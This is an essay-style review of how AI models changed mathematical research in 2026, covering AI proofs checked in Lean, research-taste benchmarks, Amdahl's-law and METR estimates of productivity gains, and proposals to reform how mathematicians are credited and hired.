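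In 2026, Pixton asked an LLM to prove a statement by a particular approach, and it produced a proof in four steps. The first contained a small observation that Pixton had missed, but the other three relied on very believable lemmas with sketchy or incorrect justifications. Pixton spent a few days trying to understand and repair them, then gave up and found a better argument. It would have been quicker to take the observation and ignore the rest.

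Litt's success came after he and his co-authors had turned a puzzle into a precise statement that was either true or false. Pixton often works on questions like "come up with a good formula for X", which he thinks LLMs have some trouble with. Such questions do not specify what would count as an answer, and deciding that may be most of the work. So an LLM may be excellent at proving lemmas and still save little time for a mathematician who spends most of it working out what the lemma should be.

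### Proving major theorems

No other stage changed so much in 2026. In April, Litt claimed in his slides only that AI had "arguably" done some higher-quality work on its own. In May, Gowers judged that a result ChatGPT 5.5 Pro had found in under two hours would make a perfectly reasonable chapter in a combinatorics PhD, as Logic Matters' *On the mathematical abilities of LLMs* (2026) records. By 13 September, Litt was writing that AI systems were "autonomously resolving major open questions".

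Leslie Ann Goldberg, who works between combinatorics, probability and theoretical computer science at Oxford, did not believe that AI could solve major problems until seeing it happen at the end of July. By 23 September, Goldberg reported in *Mathematics and AI* (2026) that a single prompt could solve some difficult problems, including some Goldberg had tried and failed to solve. In these cases, a person contributes little beyond choosing the problem. The prompt names the problem and perhaps one or two results to build on, then tells the model to keep trying, check its work carefully, and produce both a Lean proof and a paper.

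These successes do not show how often AI succeeds. In August, Pixton wrote that the base rate was quite low on problems one has reason to think are hard, and OpenAI's model fully solved only a small fraction of the problems it attempted for the October release. A low rate matters less when Lean can reject the failures. A laboratory can then make thousands of attempts and keep the few that work, whereas a mathematician who has to read every attempt in prose would soon give up.

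The results after 27 October do weaken the essay's claim at this stage. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof of September fitted Gowers's pattern, since it constructs an example of a flow that breaks down. The Riemann hypothesis, which AI has since proved, does not fit, because it asserts something about every zero of the zeta function outside the well-understood series. The generalized version, which AI also proved, does not fit either. If "humans are not obsolete" meant that people could still prove hard general theorems that AI could not help with, these results cast serious doubt on it within a month.

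The proof does not show that LLMs now have the "nose" that Gowers found lacking in August. He had said he would be persuaded by proofs that use surprising new methods which come to seem natural in hindsight. His example was the 2016 solution of the cap-set problem, which far surpassed the earlier bounds and led to a flurry of work as people realised what the new technique could do. *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?* (Pagel, 2026) describes Alpöge's announcement as four pages and the huge archive of Lean code. Until somebody extracts the ideas from the archive, it is hard to tell whether the method is beautiful and new or a vast combination of familiar steps.

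### Checking

Najib Idrissi, a mathematician at Université Paris Cité, describes a useful way to check a model's work in *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)* (3 October 2026). Idrissi gives any promising argument to two or three other models, asks them to find what is wrong with it, and then personally reads it critically. The models' objections often save time, but their agreement doesn't show that the argument is correct, because different models tend to make the same mistakes.

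As a hypothetical example, if three models each miss a certain kind of error one time in five, and do so independently, all three will miss it less than one time in a hundred. If they all miss it in the same cases, the error still gets through one time in five. But when a model objects to a line, a mathematician can check that line and decide whether the objection is correct.

Idrissi worries most about plausible passages that slip in an extra hypothesis or use a theorem where it does not apply. An LLM can surround one such mistake with a lot of sensible mathematics, so finding it takes expertise, and polished writing makes it harder to notice.

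Pixton uses LLMs to check human ideas and finds them good at it. A typical question is whether a statement is obviously false or follows from a standard argument that Pixton has forgotten. One example was the fact that any convex polytope (a polygon generalized to any number of dimensions) can be cut into simplices (triangles generalized the same way) without adding new corners. Pixton can see at a glance whether the LLM has noticed something simple. But the question needs a careful, self-contained description, and a serious answer can take up to three hours. Writing the description often clears up Pixton's confusion before any LLM has seen it. If the reply is a long argument using deep results, Pixton then has to check the LLM's argument.

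Formal proofs remove much of this work. But Idrissi notes that somebody must still compare the formal statement with the intended one and check the axioms the proof depends on. Lean lets users declare an assumption as an axiom and then accepts whatever follows from it. Idrissi would also keep auditing systems with a good record, because a model may perform differently after an update or on a new subject.

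### Choosing questions

Many mathematicians expect people to keep choosing the problems. *Evaluating mathematical merit* (Guo, August 2026) puts this first in a list of indispensable human contributions. *The mathematical sciences in an AI-enabled world* (Tao, 31 October 2026) reports a similar view from Britain's Academy for the Mathematical Sciences, that people will remain essential for identifying promising questions and providing key ideas. They may well be right, but mathematicians have a stake in believing they will still be needed, and tests would be better evidence.

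The best-known test of research taste, *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026), covers AI safety rather than mathematics. It measures how well models judge research proposals. Experienced researchers scored proposals generated by Claude Opus 4.6, discussed them, and then revised their scores. The team kept 92 pairs in which the researchers felt strongly that one proposal was better. They estimated that another human researcher would agree with these verdicts 77% of the time. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 agreed 60% of the time.

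Fable 5 got about 55 of the 92 pairs right, while guessing would get 46 on average and a human researcher would get about 71. Guessing would do at least as well as Fable 5 roughly one time in twenty-five, so this is only weak evidence that the model had any taste in these matters. Recognizing a good safety experiment may also have little in common with recognizing a good mathematical question.

A larger study had models propose research themselves. *IdeaTaste* (November 2026) gave six models the literature of four research areas as it stood in 2025, collected more than 90,000 proposals, and compared them with what the same communities published in 2026. The models chose the right topics and methods but rarely arrived at the concrete approaches that researchers went on to use. A proposal that matched no human paper could still be a good idea nobody had thought of yet, but experts who did not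 know which proposals came from AI rated the unmatched ones lowest, so most were apparently not missed opportunities. It is unclear how far the finding carries over to pure mathematics, where a question can be valuable without any plan for answering it.

*The Scientific Research Taste Benchmark (SciTaste-Bench)* (2026), released in October, tests ten models on judging how innovative papers are in six fields, including mathematics. Most of them did better with tools for looking up bibliographic data. The correct answers come from an index computed from data about the papers, so a model could score well by predicting a paper's standing without knowing why the mathematics is interesting. Judging a finished paper is also much easier than coming up with the question it answers.

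Gowers suggests why taste might come late. LLMs learn largely from finished proofs, which don't show how their authors chose a direction or what they abandoned. People don't learn much from other people's false starts either, but they do learn from their own. He speculates that penalizing a model in training for exploring too many dead ends might help. His explanation is about taste in approaches, but published papers probably also leave out the questions their authors considered and dropped.

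Braverman makes a different argument in his guest post of 4 December, one that no benchmark could refute. Scott Aaronson, who hosted the post, summarises its theme as a final stronghold for human mathematicians, "imposing our will" about which mathematics is interesting and worth doing. If people decide what they want to know, a model with excellent taste could advise them without taking over the decision. People would then still have a role, though it might not require many professional mathematicians.

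### Writing and reorganizing

LLMs write well when a person has already decided what to say. Pixton makes slides for talks by writing a paragraph for each slide, with instructions for diagrams in brackets, and having a coding agent do all the formatting. In December 2025, while finishing a paper with Lam in Bonn, Litt gave the newly released GPT 5.2 Pro a harder task. The draft only sketched the proofs of two lemmas, and he raced the model to write them out in full. Litt finished first, but both of the model's proofs were essentially correct, and he preferred its handling of one step to his own and used it in the paper. He also finds LLMs "OK editors" when he asks for line-by-line comments.

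AI models do much worse at deciding what matters. In August 2026 Pixton found that LLM writing is either bloated with unimportant details or so compressed that it becomes wrong or meaningless. In October Idrissi described text whose paragraphs look reasonable individually but make no progress as a whole. It spends several paragraphs on elementary details and mentions the key point only in passing. Idrissi had also seen little evidence that models can build a theory over a long stretch or decide which results a paper should revolve around. Reorganizing a paper mostly consists of making that decision, so a person who has a model write the paper still has to plan it.

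OpenAI's October release exposed this weakness on a large scale. On 13 October, Hart (2026) wrote in *Reports of my death have been exaggerated* that early indications were that much of the mathematics was correct, "albeit appallingly written". On 27 November, a month after the essay, *Proofs, Programs, and Comprehensibility* still started from the concern that OpenAI's proofs do not provide insight. It is by Letovsky (2026), who wrote a thesis in the 1980s on what it means to understand a computer program.

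One result from the *IdeaTaste* study seems to contradict this, since its experts thought that AI proposals came closest to human papers in presentation. But a research proposal is short and follows a familiar outline, whereas someone writing a paper with a new proof has to work out how to order it.

AI may be better at proving than explaining partly because proofs are easier to check. A model can use Lean to check repeatedly whether a proof works, but no program can check whether a reader will see the point. This explanation fits what happened in November, when Alpöge and Claude produced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that passed every checker but could not turn it into readable prose. AI was still as bad as the essay says at writing things down and making them clear, two of the steps on dynomight's list.

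## Why would saving hours on proofs make a mathematician only 50% more productive?

In Part 2 of the essay, dynomight puts the productivity gain from current AI at around 50%, even though AI can often do in a few minutes what used to take hours. Cutting a task from three hours to five minutes makes it 36 times faster, but AI speeds up only some of the steps in "doing math", and the others take about as long as before.

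Dynomight compares faster proofs to a faster plane on a trip from an apartment in London to a friend's place in Rome. Even if the plane flew ten times faster, you would still have to get to the airport and wait to board. Suppose the trip takes seven hours, including two and a half in the air. The faster plane cuts the flight to fifteen minutes and the trip to four and three-quarter hours, which is about 1.5 times as fast. An instant flight would save only another fifteen minutes.

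A mathematician who is 50% more productive does 1.5 times as much work in the same time. The original amount of work then takes two-thirds as long, which saves a third of the hours, not half.

### Amdahl's law

Computer designers call the formula for this Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who argued in 1967 that extra processors speed up only the work that a computer can split between them:

*S* = 1/((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

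Here *p* is the fraction of the original time spent on the part that gets faster, and *s* is how many times faster that part becomes. *S* is the overall speedup, which is the time the whole job took before AI divided by the time it takes with AI. If the original time is 1, the unchanged part still takes 1 − *p* and the faster part takes *p*/*s*. The new time is the sum of these, so *S* is 1 divided by that sum.

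Suppose a mathematician spends 40 hours on a short paper, 15 on proofs and 25 on other work, so *p* is 0.375. If AI makes proving ten times faster, the 15 hours become 1.5 and the paper takes 26.5 hours. The overall speedup is 40/26.5, or 1.51, very close to Dynomight's estimate. If proving became instant, the paper would still take 25 hours, so the speedup could never exceed 1.6.

Once proving is ten times faster, even a perfect prover would save this mathematician only another hour and a half. Cutting the other 25 hours by a fifth would save five hours and raise the speedup from 1.51 to 1.86. So making the AI slightly better at writing papers or choosing lemmas would help more than making it perfect at proofs.

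The formula also gives a rough idea of what dynomight's figures imply. For an overall speedup of 1.5, *p* has to be 0.37 if AI does its part ten times faster, and 0.34 if 36 times faster. So the two claims are consistent if AI has taken over a little more than a third of the old hours, but the essay gives no breakdown of hours that would confirm this.

In the formula, *p* is the share of time spent on proofs before AI arrives, which is easy to confuse with the share afterwards. Cunningham (2026), in *LLM Time-Saving and Demand Theory*, asks how the answer changes if you measure the share after people start using LLMs. In the example, proving takes 1.5 of the 26.5 hours after AI arrives, or just under 6%. Somebody who used that figure for *p* would calculate a speedup of only 1.05 and conclude that AI hardly mattered.

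### How the formula can fail

Applying Amdahl's law here assumes that AI creates no new work, that each paper needs the same mix of stages as before, and that the results are worth as much as they were. All three assumptions are doubtful in mathematics.

The simplest problem is that AI creates new work. If the mathematician in the example has to spend four hours checking AI's proofs, the paper takes 30.5 hours and the speedup falls from 1.51 to 1.31. Four hours isn't a pessimistic figure, because if one AI proof in four is right and each takes an hour to check, finding a correct one takes four hours on average. Checking for 13.5 hours would erase the whole gain, and Pixton probably spent longer than that during the few days of trying to repair one flawed AI proof.

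The First Proof challenge gives some idea of how much mathematicians may have to check. In *A New Consciousness of Mathematics*, Panidapu says that LLMs solved six to eight of the challenge's ten problems, but quotes Litt's remark that the solutions are among "an enormous amount of garbage". Formal proofs in Lean would remove most of this checking.

The assumption of a fixed mix probably makes the formula too pessimistic. A mathematician with a fast prover can use it to save thought, for instance by having AI try ten versions of a lemma instead of working out which one is likely to be true. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, uses a formula that allows for this sort of substitution. METR (2026) applies it to AI researchers who divide their time between coding and other work, but it works just as well for proving:

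*U* = [*β* *g*<sup>*σ*−1</sup> + (1 − *β*)]<sup>1/(*σ*−1)</sup>

*U* is the overall speedup, *β* is the share of time that went on coding (here, proving) before AI, and *g* is how many times faster that work becomes. The new quantity is *σ*, the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one kind of output can make up for less of the other. If *σ* is 0, no amount of extra proving can replace any other work, and the formula turns into Amdahl's law. For the 40-hour paper, it gives these speedups:

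| *σ* | Proving ten times faster | Instant proving |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (Amdahl's law) | 1.51 | 1.60 |
| 0.25 | 1.63 | 1.87 |
| 0.5 | 1.81 | 2.56 |
| 1 | 2.37 | no limit |

Which value is right matters little while AI is only moderately fast, but it matters a great deal once proofs take almost no time. METR does not know the value for AI research, so it tries a range. In mathematics, the value presumably depends on how much people are willing to change the job.

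The remaining assumption is that the output is worth as much as before. METR (2026) distinguishes three measures of uplift. Uplift on old tasks is how much faster you can do what you would have done without AI. Uplift on new tasks is how much faster you can do what you choose to do with it. Uplift in value is how much more your work is worth. You can always carry on with the old tasks, so the uplift in value should be at least as large as the uplift on those. But it can be far smaller than the uplift on new tasks, because people take on work that wasn't worth the time it would have taken without AI. Cunningham and Whitfill (2026) call the extreme cases "Cadillac tasks" in *Formal Uplift*.

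For example, suppose a search for geometric examples takes two hours with a coding agent and would have taken 200 hours by hand, a hundredfold speedup. If the mathematician would never have spent more than ten hours on it, the result is worth at most ten hours of their work, so the true gain is at most fivefold. Anyone who remembers this as "saving 198 hours" will overestimate how much AI has helped them.

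Counting papers can also underestimate the gain. Litt and his co-authors used AI to prove a sharper result that their paper did not need, which improved the paper but did not produce another one. Dynomight does not say whether "50% more productive" means more mathematics, better mathematics or both.

### What happened to programmers

Few such measurements exist for mathematicians, but there are several for programmers, who notice the same contrast as dynomight. Mert Demirer, an economist at MIT, told MIT Sloan that developers reportedly do "in a matter of minutes what used to take an entire day".

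In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, and compared what the two did next. The tools came in three generations: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone. With all three, developers wrote about 17 times as many lines of code, made 180% more commits (saved bundles of related changes), and worked on 50% more projects. But they put out only 30% more releases (packaged versions that other people can use).

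So most of the gain disappeared between writing code and releasing a product. Demirer and colleagues attribute this to the need for people to review, combine and release what AI writes. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the output of one stage and the human effort at the next. In their model, if 1% more code would normally raise output at the next stage by 0.5%, an unlimited supply of code would raise it by only 26%.

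That limit is stricter than the one from Amdahl's law because the model holds human effort at later stages fixed, whereas under Amdahl's law people can spend the hours they save on starting the next job. Demirer and colleagues acknowledge that real developers would shift their effort. Mathematicians could do the same, so the 0.25 row of the table above isn't a reliable estimate of their speedup.

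A count of releases could miss an improvement in quality, but the study found little sign of one. The number of new apps rose in most of the four large app and browser extension marketplaces it examined, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any. A growing share of new apps failed to find even a modest audience. The apps may have been worse, or people may need longer to discover them, but the data don't show which. The data also exclude software that companies write for their own use.

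*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) found that review was the bottleneck at one company. In June 2025 its chief technology officer told the engineers to use AI to double their productivity within twelve months. The measure was the number of pull requests, which are proposed code changes that colleagues normally review before accepting. The study uses records for 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

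The average active developer's monthly pull requests slightly more than doubled, from 21.2 to 44.3. But other things changed at the company too, so He and colleagues compared the change in each developer's output after they started using AI with the change among coworkers whose AI use stayed the same in those months. Their main estimate is a 46% increase. Output rose by only about 12% when a developer began using AI, and most of the gain came later, as they used it more. Because the tools were not randomly assigned, the size of the effect is less certain than its direction.

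The 46% doesn't confirm dynomight's 50%, because a pull request is one stage of making software and the extra pull requests made more work at the next stage, review. The number of pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer had twice as many to handle. People did more reviewing in total than before, but the company managed the increase mostly by giving reviews to AI. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that a human reviewer commented on fell from 39% to 21%. By the end, AI reviewers covered 84%.

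This caused no obvious disaster, as the share of changes that developers later had to undo stayed flat, although that measure would miss slower damage, such as code becoming harder to maintain. So the company escaped part of Amdahl's limit by automating the slow stage as well as the fast one. But conditions there were unusually favourable, with no cap on AI spending and a lot of new code. AI raised output by 44% in code collections started since 2022, but by a statistically insignificant 12% in older ones.

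### Does the pattern carry over to mathematics?

The general pattern probably applies to mathematics too, because a mathematician also has to check, combine and present whatever AI produces. But the specific numbers don't apply. Pull requests are similar enough to count, whereas one theorem can be worth more than a hundred others, so we could learn little about productivity from a 30% increase in papers. Demirer and colleagues also warn that software is by far the most advanced application of generative AI and that their estimates may not hold elsewhere.

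Mathematicians also have less room than software companies to skip reviews, because a single gap can make a proof worthless, while a company can release a program with minor faults and fix them later. But Lean can establish that every step of a formal proof is valid, whereas ordinary software tests cover only some of the ways a program might run. If formal proofs became routine, the checking stage could shrink much more in mathematics than it has in software. Mathematicians would then spend most of their remaining time finding questions and explaining the answers, which AI does less well.

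AI research may be a better comparison than ordinary programming because, like math, it involves choosing questions, and the evidence from it is more encouraging. METR spent 11 weeks investigating whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI and found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

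If that is right, human stages do not always hold research back as much as the software figures suggest. But the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot examine much of the basis for the estimate. A company can also measure its progress on well-defined tasks far more easily than a mathematician can measure progress towards a good theory.

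### How well can people judge their own speedup?

The 50% is one person's impression, and there is good evidence that such impressions can be badly wrong. In the first half of 2025, METR ran a trial with 16 experienced open-source developers, who chose 246 tasks from their own to-do lists. METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each task. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39% (METR, 2026). But the developers overestimated AI's time savings by about 40 percentage points on average (METR, 2026), which means they thought it was saving them about a fifth of their time.

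METR (2025) thought the trial showed much more robustly that "people are bad at estimating speedup from AI" than that AI slows developers down, though most people remember it for the slowdown.

An error of that size would wipe out dynomight's gain. Being 50% more productive means taking 33% less time, and adding 40 percentage points turns that into 7% more time. The correction shouldn't be applied literally to a mathematician using the models of October 2026, but the cause of the error may well be the same. People probably find it easier to remember the afternoon when AI saved them three hours than the many short spells they spent prompting, waiting and fixing. The essay's estimate does allow for the slow stages, though, and is far lower than AI's speed at single tasks would suggest.

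METR began a second trial in August 2025, with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. The original developers took 18% less time with AI and the new ones 4% less, but both confidence intervals included zero. METR considers the results unreliable and thinks they probably understate the benefit, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and between 30% and 50% of participants held back some tasks because they did not want to risk having to do them without AI. One developer avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take twenty without it.

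Those are the tasks on which AI should help most. The same problem would affect any trial with mathematicians who, as dynomight puts it, find AI "almost impossible to do without". Their work would also be hard to divide into suitable pieces. The developers in the first trial split large projects into tasks of an hour or two, but a mathematician who is stuck on a theorem for three months cannot split the work that way.

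Surveys avoid these problems, but they again rely on self-estimates. Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, 129 of them academics and PhD students. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. The median estimate for the increase in the value of their work was lower, between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the question's wording. Dynomight's 1.5 is near the bottom of that range, so it is fairly modest compared with what other users of these tools report.

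But many people can share the same mistaken impression. Looking back, the respondents estimated that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, when METR's first trial was under way and AI was slowing down the developers taking part. The two groups were mostly different people doing different work, so the results don't directly contradict each other. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more measures of value. METR could check the work of two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, possibly because they knew about the trial.

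Pixton's estimate of at most 15%, from August 2026, is based on the same kind of introspection as dynomight's. Their estimates might differ because they work in different fields, use different tools or spend their days differently, or because one of them judged badly.

Any such figure may also go out of date quickly. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot study in which every participant had eight hours to make the same AI training script run faster. Participants were randomly assigned to work with either Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, or the newer Claude Fable 5, released in June. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match the others' eight-hour results, a speedup of 1.8 from a few months of progress in the models.

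Everybody in the pilot had some AI, so nobody had a reason to refuse to take part. Researchers could use the same design to time mathematicians proving a lemma that somebody else had chosen. This would show how much faster they prove it with one model than with another. But *s* in Amdahl's law is the speedup from working with AI compared to working without it, so measuring it would still require some mathematicians willing to work without AI.

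## How might mathematicians work if proofs became cheap?

In Part 3, dynomight admits to still "sort of" following an old routine for "doing math" and automating only certain parts of it, then asks, "That can't be right, can it?" The estimate of a 50% gain assumes this routine, which dynomight doubts will last.

The essay compares proofs to batteries. If batteries fell to 1% of their current cost, people would find uses for them that made no sense before and change how they generate power, and the whole energy system would probably end up different. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a battery costs $100 per kilowatt-hour of capacity and a house uses 10 kilowatt-hours a day. Some households would spend a few hundred dollars to store enough for one evening, but none would spend $90,000 to store enough for three months of winter. At 1% of the price, the winter's supply would cost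 $900, and a house with enough solar panels could run until spring on power stored in summer. Its owner would want more panels and might not want a grid connection.

Dynomight expects AI that is good at proofs to lead to an equally different way of doing math, but does not claim to know what it will be.

The price of proofs may have fallen nearly that far. Litt and Besiroglu's bet put the cost of a paper by human experts at about $100,000. Leech and colleagues estimate that an average result in OpenAI's October release cost $100 to $1,000. Only about one attempt in seventeen gave a full solution, so if failures cost as much as successes, each full solution cost $1,700 to $17,000, or 2% to 17% of the human price. The comparison is crude because the bet concerned papers as good as the best few of the year, which most of the October results presumably were not, and because the AI figure leaves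 out checking and rewriting.

*Where will all the papers go?* (Craven, 2026) describes the halfway stage that dynomight seems to be in. Craven imagines a mathematician who already knows the outline of a proof. Her LLM saves her days by finding a paper from the 1990s from which one of her lemmas follows easily. It also finds a counterexample to another step, saving her weeks of trying to prove something false, and speeds up the program that completes the argument. Every line of the proof is hers, and the work takes half the time.

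Craven also points out that mathematicians have absorbed such gains before. To find a half-remembered paper, they used to look up the author in the 1954 volume of *Mathematical Reviews*, then the 1955 volume, and so on. Online search made this unnecessary without changing what a paper was or how anyone got a job. So a tool can help a great deal without changing the old routine, and dynomight's "can't be right" is too quick as a general argument.

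AI may be harder to fit into the old routine, though. Idrissi sees no good reason to let a machine prove Lemma 3.2 but not Theorem A, and once it may prove both, there is no obvious point in that routine where it should stop. Idrissi has also finally started working through years of notes on things that looked interesting "for later", which is closer to taking on new work than to doing the same work with less effort.

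### What happened in factories

Electric power is a well-documented case of a new input that did little until people rebuilt the work around it. The economic historian Paul David described this in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). The first commercial power stations opened in the early 1880s, but in 1899 electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories. Their share took roughly another two decades to reach half.

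In a steam-powered factory, a large engine turned long overhead shafts, and belts ran from the shafts to the machines. The machines had to stand where the shafts could reach them, often on several floors of a heavily built block, and the shafts turned all day even if only a few machines were in use. At first, owners mostly used electric motors to turn the same shafts, which saved some fuel. The larger gains came when they gave each machine its own motor. They could then put up light single-storey buildings, arrange the machines in the order of the work, and stop or move one without disturbing the rest. David estimated that the spread of electric motors accounted for about half of the acceleration in American manufacturing productivity in the 1920s.

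This supports dynomight's suspicion that the gains from automating parts of an old routine are a poor guide to the eventual gains. But the owners had a good reason to wait, because their old buildings still worked and it did not pay to scrap them. The equivalents in mathematics are careers, journals, hiring rules and skills that took people a decade to acquire, all of which are harder to abandon than a building.

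Unlike shoe manufacturers, mathematicians do not agree on what their product is. A factory that moved to a single storey still made the same shoes, and its owner could see from the accounts whether the new layout made them more cheaply. Litt lists colleagues who want to solve problems, others who think of mathematics as play or poetry, and others who want to pass on a love of it, and each group would organize mathematical work differently.

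### What theorems used to certify

Mathematics' closest equivalent to the shafts and belts may be its custom of rewarding theorems above everything else. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, David Bessis argued in April 2026 that this custom can't survive once proofs are easy to produce. Bessis, who did research in group theory before leaving to found a machine-learning company, thinks his best work was a pair of definitions that made the resulting theorem easy to prove. He never submitted the paper containing them to a journal. But he used one of the definitions to settle a classical conjecture about complex reflection groups, and that result permanently raised his standing.

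Rewarding mathematicians only for theorems worked as long as people could hardly ever prove a hard one without inventing new concepts. Solving a conjecture showed that the solver had thought of something new. Theorems are also much easier to compare than ideas, and Bessis credits the custom with limiting arbitrariness and nepotism in appointments. If a machine can prove a theorem without producing a concept that anyone else can use, a proof is no longer much evidence of new ideas.

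His example is a quarrel from early 2026. Contributors to Mathlib, the main library of mathematics in Lean, were in the middle of a multi-year project to formalize Maryna Viazovska's work on how densely spheres can fill spaces of 8 and 24 dimensions. Math Inc, a start-up, used their work, stopped communicating, and then announced a complete formal proof of 200,000 lines. Lean accepted the proof, but it had none of the general definitions and reusable lemmas that let others build on it. The mathematician Alex Kontorovich calls adding these "canonization" and describes it as extremely difficult and time-consuming. Math Inc had already received the credit for being first, so there was little reward left for doing it.

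Bessis once caused the same problem by himself. He announced a theorem at the bottom of the last slide of his last invited talk and never wrote out the proof. Since he had already claimed the result, others had little reason to write it up. The problem is older than AI, but AI can make it far more common.

He also imagined a laboratory spending billions of dollars on computing and, a year later, producing a Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis two million lines long. He didn't expect exactly this to happen. The real proof came after seven months and was more than eight times as long.

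Bessis also worries about the supply of future theorems. He uses "the Overhang" to mean all the results that would follow just from connecting things already in the literature. For example, one mathematician states a problem, a second invents a concept for some other purpose, and a third notices that the concept solves the problem. The third gets the credit but usually adds new concepts and questions while writing up the solution, which adds to the Overhang. LLMs are very well placed to find such connections, because Bessis estimates that a professional mathematician reads less than 0.1% of the literature in a career. If LLMs collect the results without adding concepts, the Overhang shrinks.

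That may not matter for a long time, since Bessis expects the Overhang to be gigantic. It is also unclear whether AI adds anything new. Litt observed that the models in February's First Proof challenge tended to continue at points where a human author would have introduced a useful new object. Over the summer, Freedman thought AI was confined to the "convex hull" of known mathematics, roughly everything between existing ideas, but after the October release it felt to him "like more".

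Bessis proposes that mathematicians tell the public plainly that the purpose of their work is understanding. He also wants an official scale of mathematical intelligence, similar to the levels for self-driving cars, so that a headline about AI solving ten set problems would also give its level, such as 3 out of 10. The scale would give weight to inventing concepts and choosing problems, which no benchmark measures well. Its weakness is that somebody has to assign the levels. Bessis wants the top ones to look out of reach, so whenever a model did well, outsiders could fairly suspect mathematicians of designing a test that machines cannot pass. He knows the argument now sounds like an excuse, which is why he wanted mathematicians to make it before they lost anything.

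He may exaggerate how strictly mathematicians follow the old code. One mathematics professor commented under the essay that the colleagues they dealt with did not seem to cling to it and cared more about what a person brought to the community. The professor added that this might be because they were not trying to settle famous conjectures themselves.

### Changing what departments reward

Litt reaches a similar conclusion by asking what would follow if the goal were to prove theorems. A simple program could start from the standard axioms and apply the rules of deduction forever. It could even pose open problems by listing every possible statement in alphabetical order. Nobody wants this, and the natural reply is that people want *interesting* theorems, so Litt next imagines a machine that chooses questions well and writes beautiful explanations. He thinks human mathematicians would still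 be needed, because such a machine would not by itself make anyone understand its answers. This argument persuades only people who value human understanding for its own sake. Someone who wants the answers for engineering could be content with the machine.

In August 2026 Litt gave a talk about a future in which AI is far better than people at mathematics, but human understanding stalls because of how universities are organised. He considers this a plausible default if academic mathematics does not adapt. He wants the profession to aim for good mathematics that people understand and for good mathematicians. He would keep learning seminars and students who knock on a professor's door, but is much less attached to journals and peer review. He sees a case for reform even without superhuman AI, because people can increasingly produce mathematical text without understanding it.

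If that is so, a list of publications is weaker evidence about the person who submits it than it used to be. In *Mathematics of the Future*, Etingof and Gerovitch (2026) therefore propose relying more on talks, discussion, oral examinations and joint work when hiring and training mathematicians. A candidate who can answer an unexpected question about a proof at the blackboard probably understands it, whoever or whatever found it. They also suggest research labs in which a group thinks together and checks what its AI produces, and a big cleanup in which mathematicians use AI to repair and formalize the existing literature.

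Such conversations would take a lot of time. If 300 people applied for a post and three examiners each spent two hours with every applicant, the total would be 1,800 hours, about a year's work for one person. A committee would therefore have to shorten the list first, most likely by looking at papers. Judgements of a conversation are also harder for an outsider to check than a theorem, and could bring back the favouritism that Bessis thinks theorems helped to prevent.

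Guo would keep the paper but change how committees count it. Committees would subtract everything that standard AI tools can reproduce, even if a person did it by hand, and credit what remains, such as choosing the problem, a decisive reformulation or a new concept. The rule is simple, but its results depend heavily on the date. A lemma that earned credit in January might earn none in June, and a student starting a thesis could not know which parts would count by the end.

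Litt objects generally to schemes of this kind, which reward whatever AI still does badly, such as asking questions or building theories, because models improve much faster than universities change their rules. He would plan for models that are good at everything and adjust later if they turn out not to be. But a university too slow to keep up with the models may be just as slow to undo a reform.

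*Mathematics has changed. Let's act like it* (Calegari, 2026) concentrates on universities, although AI companies are causing the upheaval. Calegari argues that mathematicians have far more control over whom they hire, what they publish and how they train students than over trillion-dollar companies. He calls OpenAI's October papers "atrociously written", but thinks mathematicians will achieve more by changing their profession's own habits than by trying to change the companies.

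Morris (2026), in *Let’s stop writing papers…*, goes further and proposes that mathematicians produce a wider variety of output instead of routinely writing papers and submitting them to journals. The essay is part of a series on publishing that starts from the observation that AI has made papers easier to produce but no quicker to referee. Morris is a postdoctoral researcher, and his position shows why the change is hard to begin. A factory owner could install new motors without waiting for other owners to do the same, but a mathematician who needs a permanent job can't safely stop writing papers while hiring committees still count them. The committees have little else to count while everybody writes papers.

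### Freedman's shared workspace and "bulk math"

Freedman has the most detailed plan for how mathematicians might work. They would work with AI in a shared space and agree to let AI companies train models on everything they type. The space would also hold a library of ideas from people. You could describe a workable idea to the AI without writing a full paper, and the AI would pass it on, with an acknowledgement, whenever it was useful in a conversation with another mathematician. The AI could also score how useful your recent ideas had been around the world, and a department could use the score in tenure decisions.

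This would reward the kind of contribution that Bessis says theorems hide. Someone who invented a good definition would earn credit each time it helped others, even if they never proved anything with it themselves. This would also suit Freedman's advice to leave loose ends to AI and work on the hardest problems. Freedman admits that mathematicians who do this risk having nothing to show for it. The cryptographer Adi Shamir once told him that he stopped working on P versus NP because he could find no test to distinguish working on it from doing nothing.

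The plan depends on reliable attribution, and Bessis notes that LLMs cannot always trace which sources an idea came from. The system that measured how far an idea had spread would also control who saw it, so an idea could get a low score because it was bad or because the AI rarely mentioned it. The scores would also undervalue slow ideas, since a definition may prove its worth only after a decade, long after the tenure decision.

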